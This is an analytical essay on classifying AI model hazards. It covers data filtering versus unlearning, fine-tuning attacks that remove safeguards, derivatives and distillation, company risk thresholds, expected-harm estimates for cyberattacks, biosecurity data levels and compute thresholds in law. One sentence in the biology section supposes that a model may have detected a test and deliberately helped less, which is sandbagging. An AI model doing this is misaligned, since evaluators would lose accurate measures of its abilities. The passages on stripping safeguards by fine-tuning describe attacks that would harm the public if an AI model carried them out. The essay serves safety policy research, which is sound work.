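*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Filtering text about biological hazards out of a model's training data made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biological abilities later as methods applied after training did. "Unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, has done much worse. The same document reports that the best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues cite methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

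In the formula, filtering raises the budget needed to reach a dangerous score. If the tenfold improvement is over methods that withstand several hundred steps, an attacker would need several thousand. That could stop a hobbyist, especially one without the right data, but a team with a million dollars could probably afford it. Filtering might therefore lower a file's category only when the attacker's budget is small.

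The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. They expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology, but it didn't. This is a fairly weak test of filtering, since a lot of biology data remained and the two models may differ in other ways. The team also saw a possible advantage, because attackers may not gain much quickly by adding back data whose removal made little difference.

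Evo 2 was trained on DNA sequences, but its developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later fine-tuned it on data from 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify SARS-CoV-2 variants that evade the immune system. Leaving out the genomes didn't prevent this, though it may have limited how much the model could relearn.

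Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest that removing training data about a whole field of science or engineering gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic or trying to prevent a general tendency such as toxic language. Whether filtering would work for hacking is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. One filtering system that O'Brien helped develop used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

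Tools also limit the benefit of filtering, because a model that lacks a dangerous fact may still be able to use it if a search engine supplies it. A test that includes web browsing, as OpenAI's biology test did, will therefore show less benefit from filtering than a test of the model's memory. The lower estimate seems right, because an attacker can use a search engine too.

### What a derivative inherits

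Nobody could run a million-dollar test on every derivative of every open model. The formula offers a shortcut. Suppose that testers have classified a model for a budget of $5 million and somebody spends $200,000 on fine-tuning it. Whatever an attacker could get from the new version for another $4.8 million, they could also have got from the original for $5 million, by making the same changes first. In general, if a derivative costs c to make,

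U(derivative, B − c) ≤ U(original, B)

A derivative that costs little to make can therefore take the original's category as its maximum without another test. Its maker could still pay for a test to show that it belongs in a lower category.

The rule has two limits. First, small changes add up, so ten rounds of fine-tuning at $1 million each put the model outside the original test's budget, and someone has to test it again. Second, any real test may miss the maximum, so a derivative can turn out to be more dangerous than its parent's category allows. This would be evidence that the parent's category was too low, and the parent and its other derivatives would need to be reassessed.

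A derivative inherits the original model's ceiling but not its safe behaviour. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or release mode. Developers also need to know which model a derivative came from. They can embed identifying signals in the weights, but these are harder to maintain once anyone can modify the file.

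### Hard cases

A base model and its safety-trained version should usually share a category, because removing refusals takes few resources. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between models with and without intact safeguards grows with model size, so labelling only the safe version becomes more misleading as models grow. However, the safety-trained version can be more dangerous than the base model, because developers also use later training to teach models to reason and use tools, and an attacker might lack the resources to repeat that work. In that case, the safety-trained version belongs in the higher category even though it refuses more requests.

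Adapters are an odder case. An adapter is a small add-on file that stores changes to a model's weights, and it does nothing without the model it was made for. For a grid of 8,000 by 8,000 weights, or 64 million numbers, a common method stores two thin grids, one 8,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,000, and multiplies them to get the change. The two thin grids hold 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the original.

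The GHS has a class for substances that give off flammable gas in contact with water. An adapter's label could likewise name the second ingredient, the model it works with, and give the category of the pair. If the adapter was cheap to make, the original model's category should already allow for it. But if it required a lot of money or a secret dataset, publishing it makes it nearly free for everyone else, and the original model's bound rises even though its file hasn't changed.

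Rounding each weight to fewer digits reduces a model's capabilities only slightly, so the compressed copy keeps the original's category by default and cannot be placed in a higher one. Extreme compression may ruin the model, and a test could then justify a lower category.

An encrypted model file should keep its hazard category, because anyone with the 32-byte key can recover the full model. Applied literally, the formula would rate the file as harmless, since nobody could break good encryption for $5 million. It makes more sense to treat encryption as packaging, like the cap on the acid bottle, which can justify lighter handling rules if the encryption is good.

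Splitting a file raises a similar problem. The earlier hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights needs at least 20 chips to run, so a typical chip holds about 5% of it. If fragments had no category, a data centre could run even the most dangerous model without any machine holding a classified file. The category should apply to any set of fragments from which someone could rebuild a working model within the budget, including an incomplete set if an attacker could afford to retrain the missing part.

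A student model, which learns from another model's outputs and may share none of its weights, should get its hazard category from its own test results. Anthropic worries that copying Fable 5 in this way could spread abilities close to the frontier without suitable safeguards. Being a student is a good reason to test a model, particularly if its makers collected answers in a dangerous subject. But a rule that every student inherits its teacher's category would cover far too much. Fable 5 itself learned partly from synthetic data generated by other models, according to its system card, and a student may pick up its teacher's writing style but none of its skill at hacking.

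Many weak models working together are the hardest case. Part of the problem fits the formula, because an attacker can use the budget to run many copies of one model. Whether this helps depends on the task. When Wallace and colleagues had copies of gpt-oss vote on multiple-choice biology questions, its scores didn't improve. Repeated attempts work better in hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in has succeeded. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level puzzles. That may be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

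A hazard category for a single file can't cover the danger of combining different models. An attacker can break a harmful project into innocent-looking questions for a strong, well-guarded model and give the rest to a weak model with no safeguards. Each file might deserve its low category on its own. Chemical labels can warn people not to mix bleach with acid because chemists know which common products react. But the 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face form about 20 billion possible pairs, too many to test. Someone has to assess the system that combines the models, or watch how people use it.

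### One set of weights, two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 show why AI needs two units of classification. Anthropic's system card confirms that they have "the same underlying model weights". Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as "sharing identical model weights".

The products still behave very differently. ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for progress in exploiting each software flaw. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 with its safeguards off, compared with 5.56 for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards intervened in 407 of 410 test runs. When the safeguards intervene in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Anthropic considers Fable 5's cyber abilities nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. The company also planned a third version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards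 removed and the cyber safeguards still in place.

One file can therefore support three products. A product can also use several files, as Fable 5 does by relying on Opus 4.8 and separate filtering models. Anthropic can change a product without retraining the main model, as it did when it added a new filter to Fable 5 after the June suspension.

For storage and transfer, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 need a single category based on their weights, because anyone who stole the weights of one would also have the other. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. But a category based on the weights would mislead customers, because it would put the same warning on a public service that blocks nearly all hacking and a restricted one that allows it.

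A model file can have a hazard category, provided the category is listed with the budget, tools and date it is based on. The system people use needs a separate assessment, more like choosing a biosafety level for a procedure. The table lists both alongside the older schemes.

| What the scheme covers | Unit | Measured property | Conditions that affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (GHS category) | a substance or mixture, sometimes in a particular form | kind and severity of harm, such as LD50 by mouth | test method, animal species, route into the body |
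| Pathogens (risk group) | an organism | severity of disease and whether doctors can prevent or treat it | local treatments and immunity |
| Work with pathogens (biosafety level) | a procedure in a laboratory | containment that the work needs | organism, equipment, technique |
| Listed items (export controls) | a product, software or technical information | a technical parameter, a rank or simply a name | destination, buyer, intended use |
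| AI model weights (proposed) | a file, or enough fragments to rebuild a working model | highest dangerous score that testers can reach without safeguards | budget, tools, testers' skill, date |
| AI systems (proposed) | a model with its tools, safeguards and access rules | harmful tasks that its users can complete | user vetting, filters, connected software |

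## Could one scale serve every developer?

A category for a model file would help outsiders only if it meant roughly the same thing at every company. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025). Each company then wrote its own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. Anterola and colleagues report that nine of the twelve set capability thresholds and eight state when the company would halt development. They propose minimum thresholds that all developers could share.

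### Where the companies' thresholds differ

| | Cyberattacks | Known biological weapons | New biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. Critical: does something similar against hardened targets without human help | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat |
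| Google DeepMind | one level: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | no separate level |
| Anthropic | none | gives people with basic technical training significant help | replaces the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need |

The developers' scales differ most in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, would presumably reach Google DeepMind's only cyber level, but a much weaker model might too. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It put off defining one in version 2.2 of its policy and dropped the category in version 3.0.

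Two releases in April 2026 show how developers' thresholds differ. The UK's AI Security Institute has a simulated company network, called TLO, in which a full attack takes 32 steps. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI rated the model High, added safeguards and started a vetted-access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. A developer can still add safeguards without a threshold, and Anthropic later restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners, but outsiders had no published rule against which to check its decisions.

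A model could reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's, or the reverse. OpenAI's threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much more harm would follow than in a world without generative AI. A model that automates attacks on moderately protected networks would be High at OpenAI but might not reach Google DeepMind's level if the extra damage were small. AI Lab Watch raises the possibility that AI could massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. If High requires automation, such a model could reach Google DeepMind's level without being High at OpenAI.

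Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar wording in their thresholds for known biological weapons, so differences in classification come more from how they judge the evidence. As a precaution, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as over its threshold and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. These are different models, so all three decisions may be right, but outsiders can't easily tell without results from the same tests.

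Some of the wording that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026 was already incomplete or out of date. They used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Their quotations still match version 3.1 (2026), but they missed a lower "tracked" level, added in April, for models that create a material risk of significant but not severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

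Their quotation of OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology also seems to be shortened. It omits that the matching tier in OpenAI's governance framework allows testers to connect the model to tools and equipment. A model that needs a robotic laboratory could therefore meet the full wording but not the shortened one.

Anthropic has since revised its threshold for new weapons. It had already conceded that "many models already" gave developers of such weapons significant help if the old wording was read literally. OpenAI is revising its framework too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anyone who maintained a common scale would have to keep up with such changes.

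### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues try to translate the companies' thresholds for misuse into one unit, the extra harm that a model would cause in a year. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds.

Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $10 million in harm. The expected annual harm without AI is 1,000 × 0.01 × $10 million = $100 million. If a publicly available model raises the success rate to 2%, the total becomes $200 million, so the model adds $100 million. Under the invented release multipliers from the earlier example, the added harm would be $20 million if only vetted users had access (0.2) and $300 million if the weights were open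 (3).

The three terms multiply, so increases in them compound. If the model also let criminals make 1,500 attempts, the total would be 1,500 × 0.02 × $10 million = $300 million, and the added harm would double to $200 million.

If two companies use the formula and reach different totals, they can also check whether they disagree about the number of attackers, the attackers' chances of success or the damage. They can't easily do this with phrases such as "meaningful help" and "severe scale".

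### The results for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack and estimate how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add to each. For phishing, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI. They also assume that AI adds 20% more attempts, that 12% of the added attempts succeed, and that each success costs $10,000. The added harm is therefore 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year.

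| Release condition | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | less than $0.01 billion |

The researchers compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the California figure applies to a single incident and their totals cover a year of mostly small crimes. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what a public API allows (1 / 67.9).

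The total depends surprisingly little on how well the model can hack. Phishing, scams, common malware and ransomware attacks on smaller companies account for $49.65 billion, or 73% of the public API figure. On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the TLO attack would still add about $49.9 billion, and GPT-5.5 would add $55.9 billion. Mythos Preview's total is only 36% higher than the total for the model that always fails. Because the method puts all three so far above $1 billion, it isn't much use for sorting models, though it may still help a developer compare ways of releasing one.

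Even that comparison relies on guesses. For vetted access, the multipliers range from 0.001 for low-skill criminals to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. If the true multipliers were a little over three times as large, vetted access would also exceed $1 billion. The estimate for attacks on large companies is also uncertain. Mythos Preview's TLO results suggest a 60% success rate, but multiplying estimates for the separate steps of an attack gives 8.4%.

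The calculation also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders, which makes the total too high. But it applies the higher success rates only to the extra attacks, which lowers the total. If existing phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, the added harm from phishing would rise from $19.2 billion to $35.2 billion. Anterola and colleagues limit their firm conclusion to the public API, whose added harm exceeds $1 billion even if they start from the lowest estimate of cybercrime.

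Their proposed minimum threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once its success rate on the full TLO attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens, was distinguishable from zero. The researchers require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, a standard range for a success rate, to be above zero. This is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the matter, but a single success is enough to meet the requirement. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. The researchers do at least require testers to fix the number of runs in advance.

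This rule would have treated GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview alike in April, which is a clear improvement. But OpenAI's leading models have since broken through the much harder Zero Energy network, so a test based only on completing TLO is too easy to separate them from GPT-5.5. The proposal has higher steps for finding and exploiting real software flaws and for breaking into hardened targets without help, but it doesn't set pass marks for them.

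### Why there is no figure for biology

The researchers could not produce a similar figure for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that there are no useful records of how often people try, how often they succeed or how much harm results. Experts can estimate these numbers, but nobody can check the estimates against real attacks.

The probability of success is also harder to estimate as a single number. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage. Suppose that five stages each have a 50% chance of success and one practical stage has a 1% chance. The overall probability is 0.5⁵ × 0.01, or about 0.03%. An AI model that guaranteed success at the planning stage would raise this to only about 0.06%, while a model that raised the practical stage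 from 1% to 10% would raise it to about 0.3%.

Current tests mostly measure planning and troubleshooting, so they provide little evidence about the practical stages that matter most. They may also understate the danger, because someone who fails to obtain materials one way may be able to try another. Better design software and automated laboratories could make the practical stages easier.

Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering a whole attack. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the ratios had no confidence intervals, so these differences could be noise. Opus 4.6 might also have detected the test and given less help than it could.

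Anterola and colleagues describe a future threshold instead of setting one now. A panel of experts would estimate how much AI helps at each practical stage, and a computer would use those estimates to run many simulations. The threshold might apply if AI doubled the chance of success in at least a tenth of them. That would be suitably cautious, but nobody has collected the estimates yet.

### A rule for automated AI research

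The third proposal bases its threshold on the pace of progress instead of expected harm, because faster AI research could make many different dangers worse. A company would cross the threshold if, for at least three months, AI caused its models to improve at least five times faster than an earlier trend.

The multiple of five comes from OpenAI's Critical threshold, and Anterola and colleagues argue that it is compatible with Anthropic's threshold of doubling the rate of progress. Doubling the rate for a year gives (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress, and five times the rate for three months gives (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months. Google DeepMind requires only that progress is "substantially accelerating", which either number could satisfy.

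They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best score rose from 145 with Opus 4.5 to 161 with Mythos Preview, 134 days later. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 in the earlier period they chose, and well short of five times.

The two companies' rules are less compatible than they appear from the arithmetic. A company that doubled its rate of progress for ten years would gain a decade of extra progress without ever reaching five times the trend. Anthropic may already be on such a path, since it said in November that it had met its own threshold. The common rule is meant as a minimum, but it would probably not apply in this case. A rule based on the total months of extra progress over a longer period would cover both a short burst and a slower,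 lasting acceleration.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Another approach is to classify the data used to train a model. Developers can disagree about what a model can do, but those using the same labelled dataset at least start from the same label. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data. Despite the similar name, these don't correspond to biosafety levels (BSLs), so work at BSL-3 doesn't necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

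| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | anything not covered below, which includes most biological data | none, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | traits such as host range and stability in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | verified identity, hardware keys |
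| BDL-3 | how viruses that infect people spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | approval of each use, secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | what makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | screening of users in advance, tighter monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists run their software where the data is stored instead of downloading the data, and staff check what leaves. Bloomfield and colleagues would also bar scientists from taking out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. The class of the data would therefore determine how people could handle the model.

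The proposal covers only new data. The researchers want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write detailed rules for both privately funded and government-funded scientists. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, get a review by a guaranteed deadline and be able to appeal. The restrictions would be lifted for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly could save lives.

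Some evidence supports the basic idea. The protein-design model ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests after its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2 also did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. The retraining described earlier would have been harder if the missing data had been difficult to obtain.

The main scientific objection is that a model may not need the most restricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, but acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences. If larger models can do this well, BDL-1 data could give them abilities that the scheme reserves for BDL-3 or BDL-4. Chan and colleagues also cite tests in which ESM3 often reconstructed known hazardous proteins from partial information, even though its developers had removed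 such sequences from its training data.

Bloomfield and colleagues also criticise existing US rules for relying on what scientists can "reasonably anticipate", because that is subjective. But their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They expect the board to replace this wording with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. How well the scheme worked would depend on those lists, which don't exist yet.

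Without public money, small laboratories couldn't afford the computing needed to train a large model inside a secure environment. The scheme would also do little if a laboratory in another country published equivalent data, so its authors say it needs wide international adoption in the long run.

### Grading openness and biological tools

Özcan and colleagues propose grading access to the weights. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, as with some medical databases. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these forms of open access.

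A vetted download is much less secure than a sandbox, because each recipient gets a file they can copy. The Meta model that leaked in 2023, for example, had been available only to approved researchers. Vetted downloads therefore make most sense for models whose full release would be undesirable but not disastrous. The proposal doesn't define these boundaries, and leaves government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds and tests.

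In biology, access to AI tools doesn't currently follow their hazard very closely. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those judged potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, and the survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it.

Chan and colleagues propose their own tiers for what biological AI can do. They rate automated laboratory work and redesigning genes to evade safety screening as High, protein design as Moderate, and ordinary data analysis as Low. For each capability, they also identify the best place for a safeguard, such as human authorisation for automated experiments.

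These tiers measure risk more than hazard, because they depend on access and likely consequences as well as ability. For example, protein design moves above Moderate if the user can also order DNA. That makes the scheme useful to a laboratory deciding which safeguards it needs. But two organisations could correctly give the same tool different tiers, so nobody could label a model file with one tier and expect it to apply everywhere. The researchers call the scheme a heuristic and don't claim to have validated it.

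### A common scale or a safety case?

The main alternative to a common scale is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic has moved in this direction, as described earlier. A safety case can account for details that a scale ignores, such as who the customers are or how well a new filter works. However, two companies' safety cases are hard to compare, especially if each chooses its own tests.

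The strongest argument for a common scale is that it would let people compare models from different developers. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 model. That July, the updated R1 outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks, according to Özcan and colleagues. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may still have been less dangerous than Opus 4, and a shared test could have settled the question.

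A common scale would also give auditors a firmer standard to check developers against. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for missing a shared minimum. A company with a vague framework is therefore less likely to be penalised than one that makes precise promises.

The pressure to weaken safeguards is a more serious problem. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it can consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protection. OpenAI can relax its safeguards for a similar reason. Each decision may be sensible, since one more model adds little danger if a less protected one is already available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer could set the standard for the rest. A shared minimum would limit how far safeguards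 could weaken, if someone could enforce it.

The best argument against a common scale is that nobody knows where to set the thresholds. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. They still prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, because waiting for precise estimates could mean acting only after a disaster. This approach seems right for cybersecurity, where testers can repeat an attack on a simulated network. It is harder to defend in biology, where experts don't yet agree on what to measure.

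A badly drawn threshold can also be hard to remove once it is in law. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed four legal levels for all developers and took the capability descriptions for the first three from Anthropic. Level 3 would have required a national authority to approve the developer's safety plan before training. Level 4 would have required a formal proof that the model met its specifications, including alignment with human values. Nobody knows how to define that alignment precisely enough to prove it, so Level 4 would have amounted to a ban. Anthropic has since stopped recommending its levels to the industry, but a law based on them could have remained in force.

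A common scale can work alongside safety cases. Google DeepMind already requires a safety case before external release once a model reaches one of the company's critical levels, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A common scale could extend this to every company by fixing the tests and the score at which a safety case is due. The release decision would still depend on the safety case. The GHS similarly standardises classification but not exposure limits.

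Companies could start with cybersecurity, using a harder test than TLO. For biology, they could agree to run the same tests and publish the results before agreeing on a threshold. They would still have to settle what protection each level requires. For models that reach its cyber level, for example, Google DeepMind recommends RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It considers stricter security unnecessary because defenders can use AI too. Another company could accept the same test result and reasonably want stronger protection for the weights.

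## How far do measurable thresholds track capability?

A shared scale must be based on a quantity that every developer can measure. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have all chosen training compute. Compute is only a proxy for capability, so its usefulness depends on how closely the two are correlated.

### Why the law counts operations

Regulators want to know which models to examine before those models are finished, and compute is one of the few relevant facts available by then. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the EU AI Act's reasoning that developers have to plan and allocate computing in advance, so they should know beforehand that a model will exceed the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute is countable and detectable, and that few companies make the chips, much as few facilities enrich uranium.

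California wrote similar reasons into its law SB 53. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department should aim for simple definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. The definition is supposed to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which isn't quite the same as covering dangerous models.

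The duties below come from that text, from the European Commission's *General FAQ* and from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | above 10²⁵ FLOP | above 10²⁶ operations | above 10²⁶ operations |
| Start | duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
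| Duties for every developer above it | notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | publish a short report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | the same, but within 72 hours |
| Extra duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | no revenue test | publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | the same, plus an ownership filing every two years |
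| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The revenue test shows whether a company can afford the paperwork. It doesn't measure anything about the model, so a start-up with $400 million in sales would have lighter duties than a much larger company with identical weights. California's legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

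Compute is also harder to verify than to count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing rules rely on figures developers report themselves, and that no authority has an independent technical way to check them. Undeclared training runs are even harder to check.

### An estimate near the EU threshold

For a standard language model, the guidelines from the European Commission (2025) accept the rule of thumb used earlier:

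C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token, each weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight for each token.

If the earlier model with 70 billion weights were trained on 22 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, its training compute would be 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 8% below the EU threshold. The guidelines allow an error of 30% of the reported figure, so the true number could be between 6.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer can't be sure whether the model exceeds the threshold.

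What the developer counts can matter more than the error. Under the guidelines, the total includes the operations used to generate private synthetic training text, even text the developer threw away. Suppose the same model generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept one trillion of them among the 22 trillion training tokens. Generating each token takes only the two forward operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to about 1.06 × 10²⁵. The model is now presumed to pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. If the text had been publicly available, generating it would not have counted.

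Safety tests and failed experiments don't count either, which is sensible, since a developer shouldn't move into a stricter class by testing more.

### Same compute, different ability

A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. The Commission's own examples are awkward, because they put a model with 3.8 billion weights below this threshold and one with only 600 million above it. The larger model was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while the smaller was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

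The guidelines don't name the models, but the figures match Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, their developers report scores of about 69% for Phi-3-mini and 53% for Qwen3-0.6B, even though Phi-3-mini was trained with less compute. Both models are tiny and neither is dangerous, but they show that ranking models by compute can get their order of capability wrong, even when no one is trying to stay under a limit.

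**Better algorithms and data** let a developer get more from each operation. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b, the open model it stress-tested in 2025, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The guidelines let a developer multiply chip time by peak speed and by the share of that speed it achieves. With the figures they assume for the same chip in another example, this gives

(2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

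The compute used to train gpt-oss is a little over a third of the EU threshold, leaving aside any synthetic data. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. Yet gpt-oss correctly answered about 80% of GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with fewer than 40% for GPT-4.

Longer reasoning explains some of that gap. Like other recent models, gpt-oss can work through a problem at length before it answers, and users can choose how long. OpenAI reports that the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from about 50% at the lowest setting to more than 90% at the highest, with the same weights and therefore the same training compute. On the science questions, gpt-oss still scored about 67% at the lowest setting, so better training must account for much of its lead over GPT-4.

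*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests that a threshold could include the operations a model uses to answer questions. It seems more workable to apply the compute threshold only to training and test the model at a stated reasoning budget, because a developer doesn't know at release how long its customers will let the model reason, and the developer of an open-weight model never finds out.

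Access to tools has a similar effect. At the lowest reasoning setting, gpt-oss scored about 50% on the same competition without running code and about 73% when it could. Mathematics is a harmless use, but a model that can run code can also run a network scanner.

**Learning from a stronger model** may be the worst case for a compute threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight model on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with its much larger R1 model. The resulting model solved about 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same starting model reached 47% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

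When the EU guidelines count a student model's training compute, they leave out the compute used to train its teacher. Suppose a teacher has a trillion weights and took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Generating 10 billion tokens of training data for the student takes 2 × 10¹² × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is one five-thousandth of the teacher's training compute and would hardly change the student's official total.

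Counting the teacher's training compute would be no better, because every student of that teacher would then exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, however little it had learned. As first signed, New York's RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition has only the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's summary.

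**Specialised biological models** can be useful for dangerous work even when trained with comparatively little compute. Evo 2, the DNA model described earlier, has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU threshold and about one forty-fifth of the American ones. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't be enough to bring it under these laws. California's law covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, and the EU's usual test for a general-purpose model is whether it can generate language, images or video. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for biological-sequence models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

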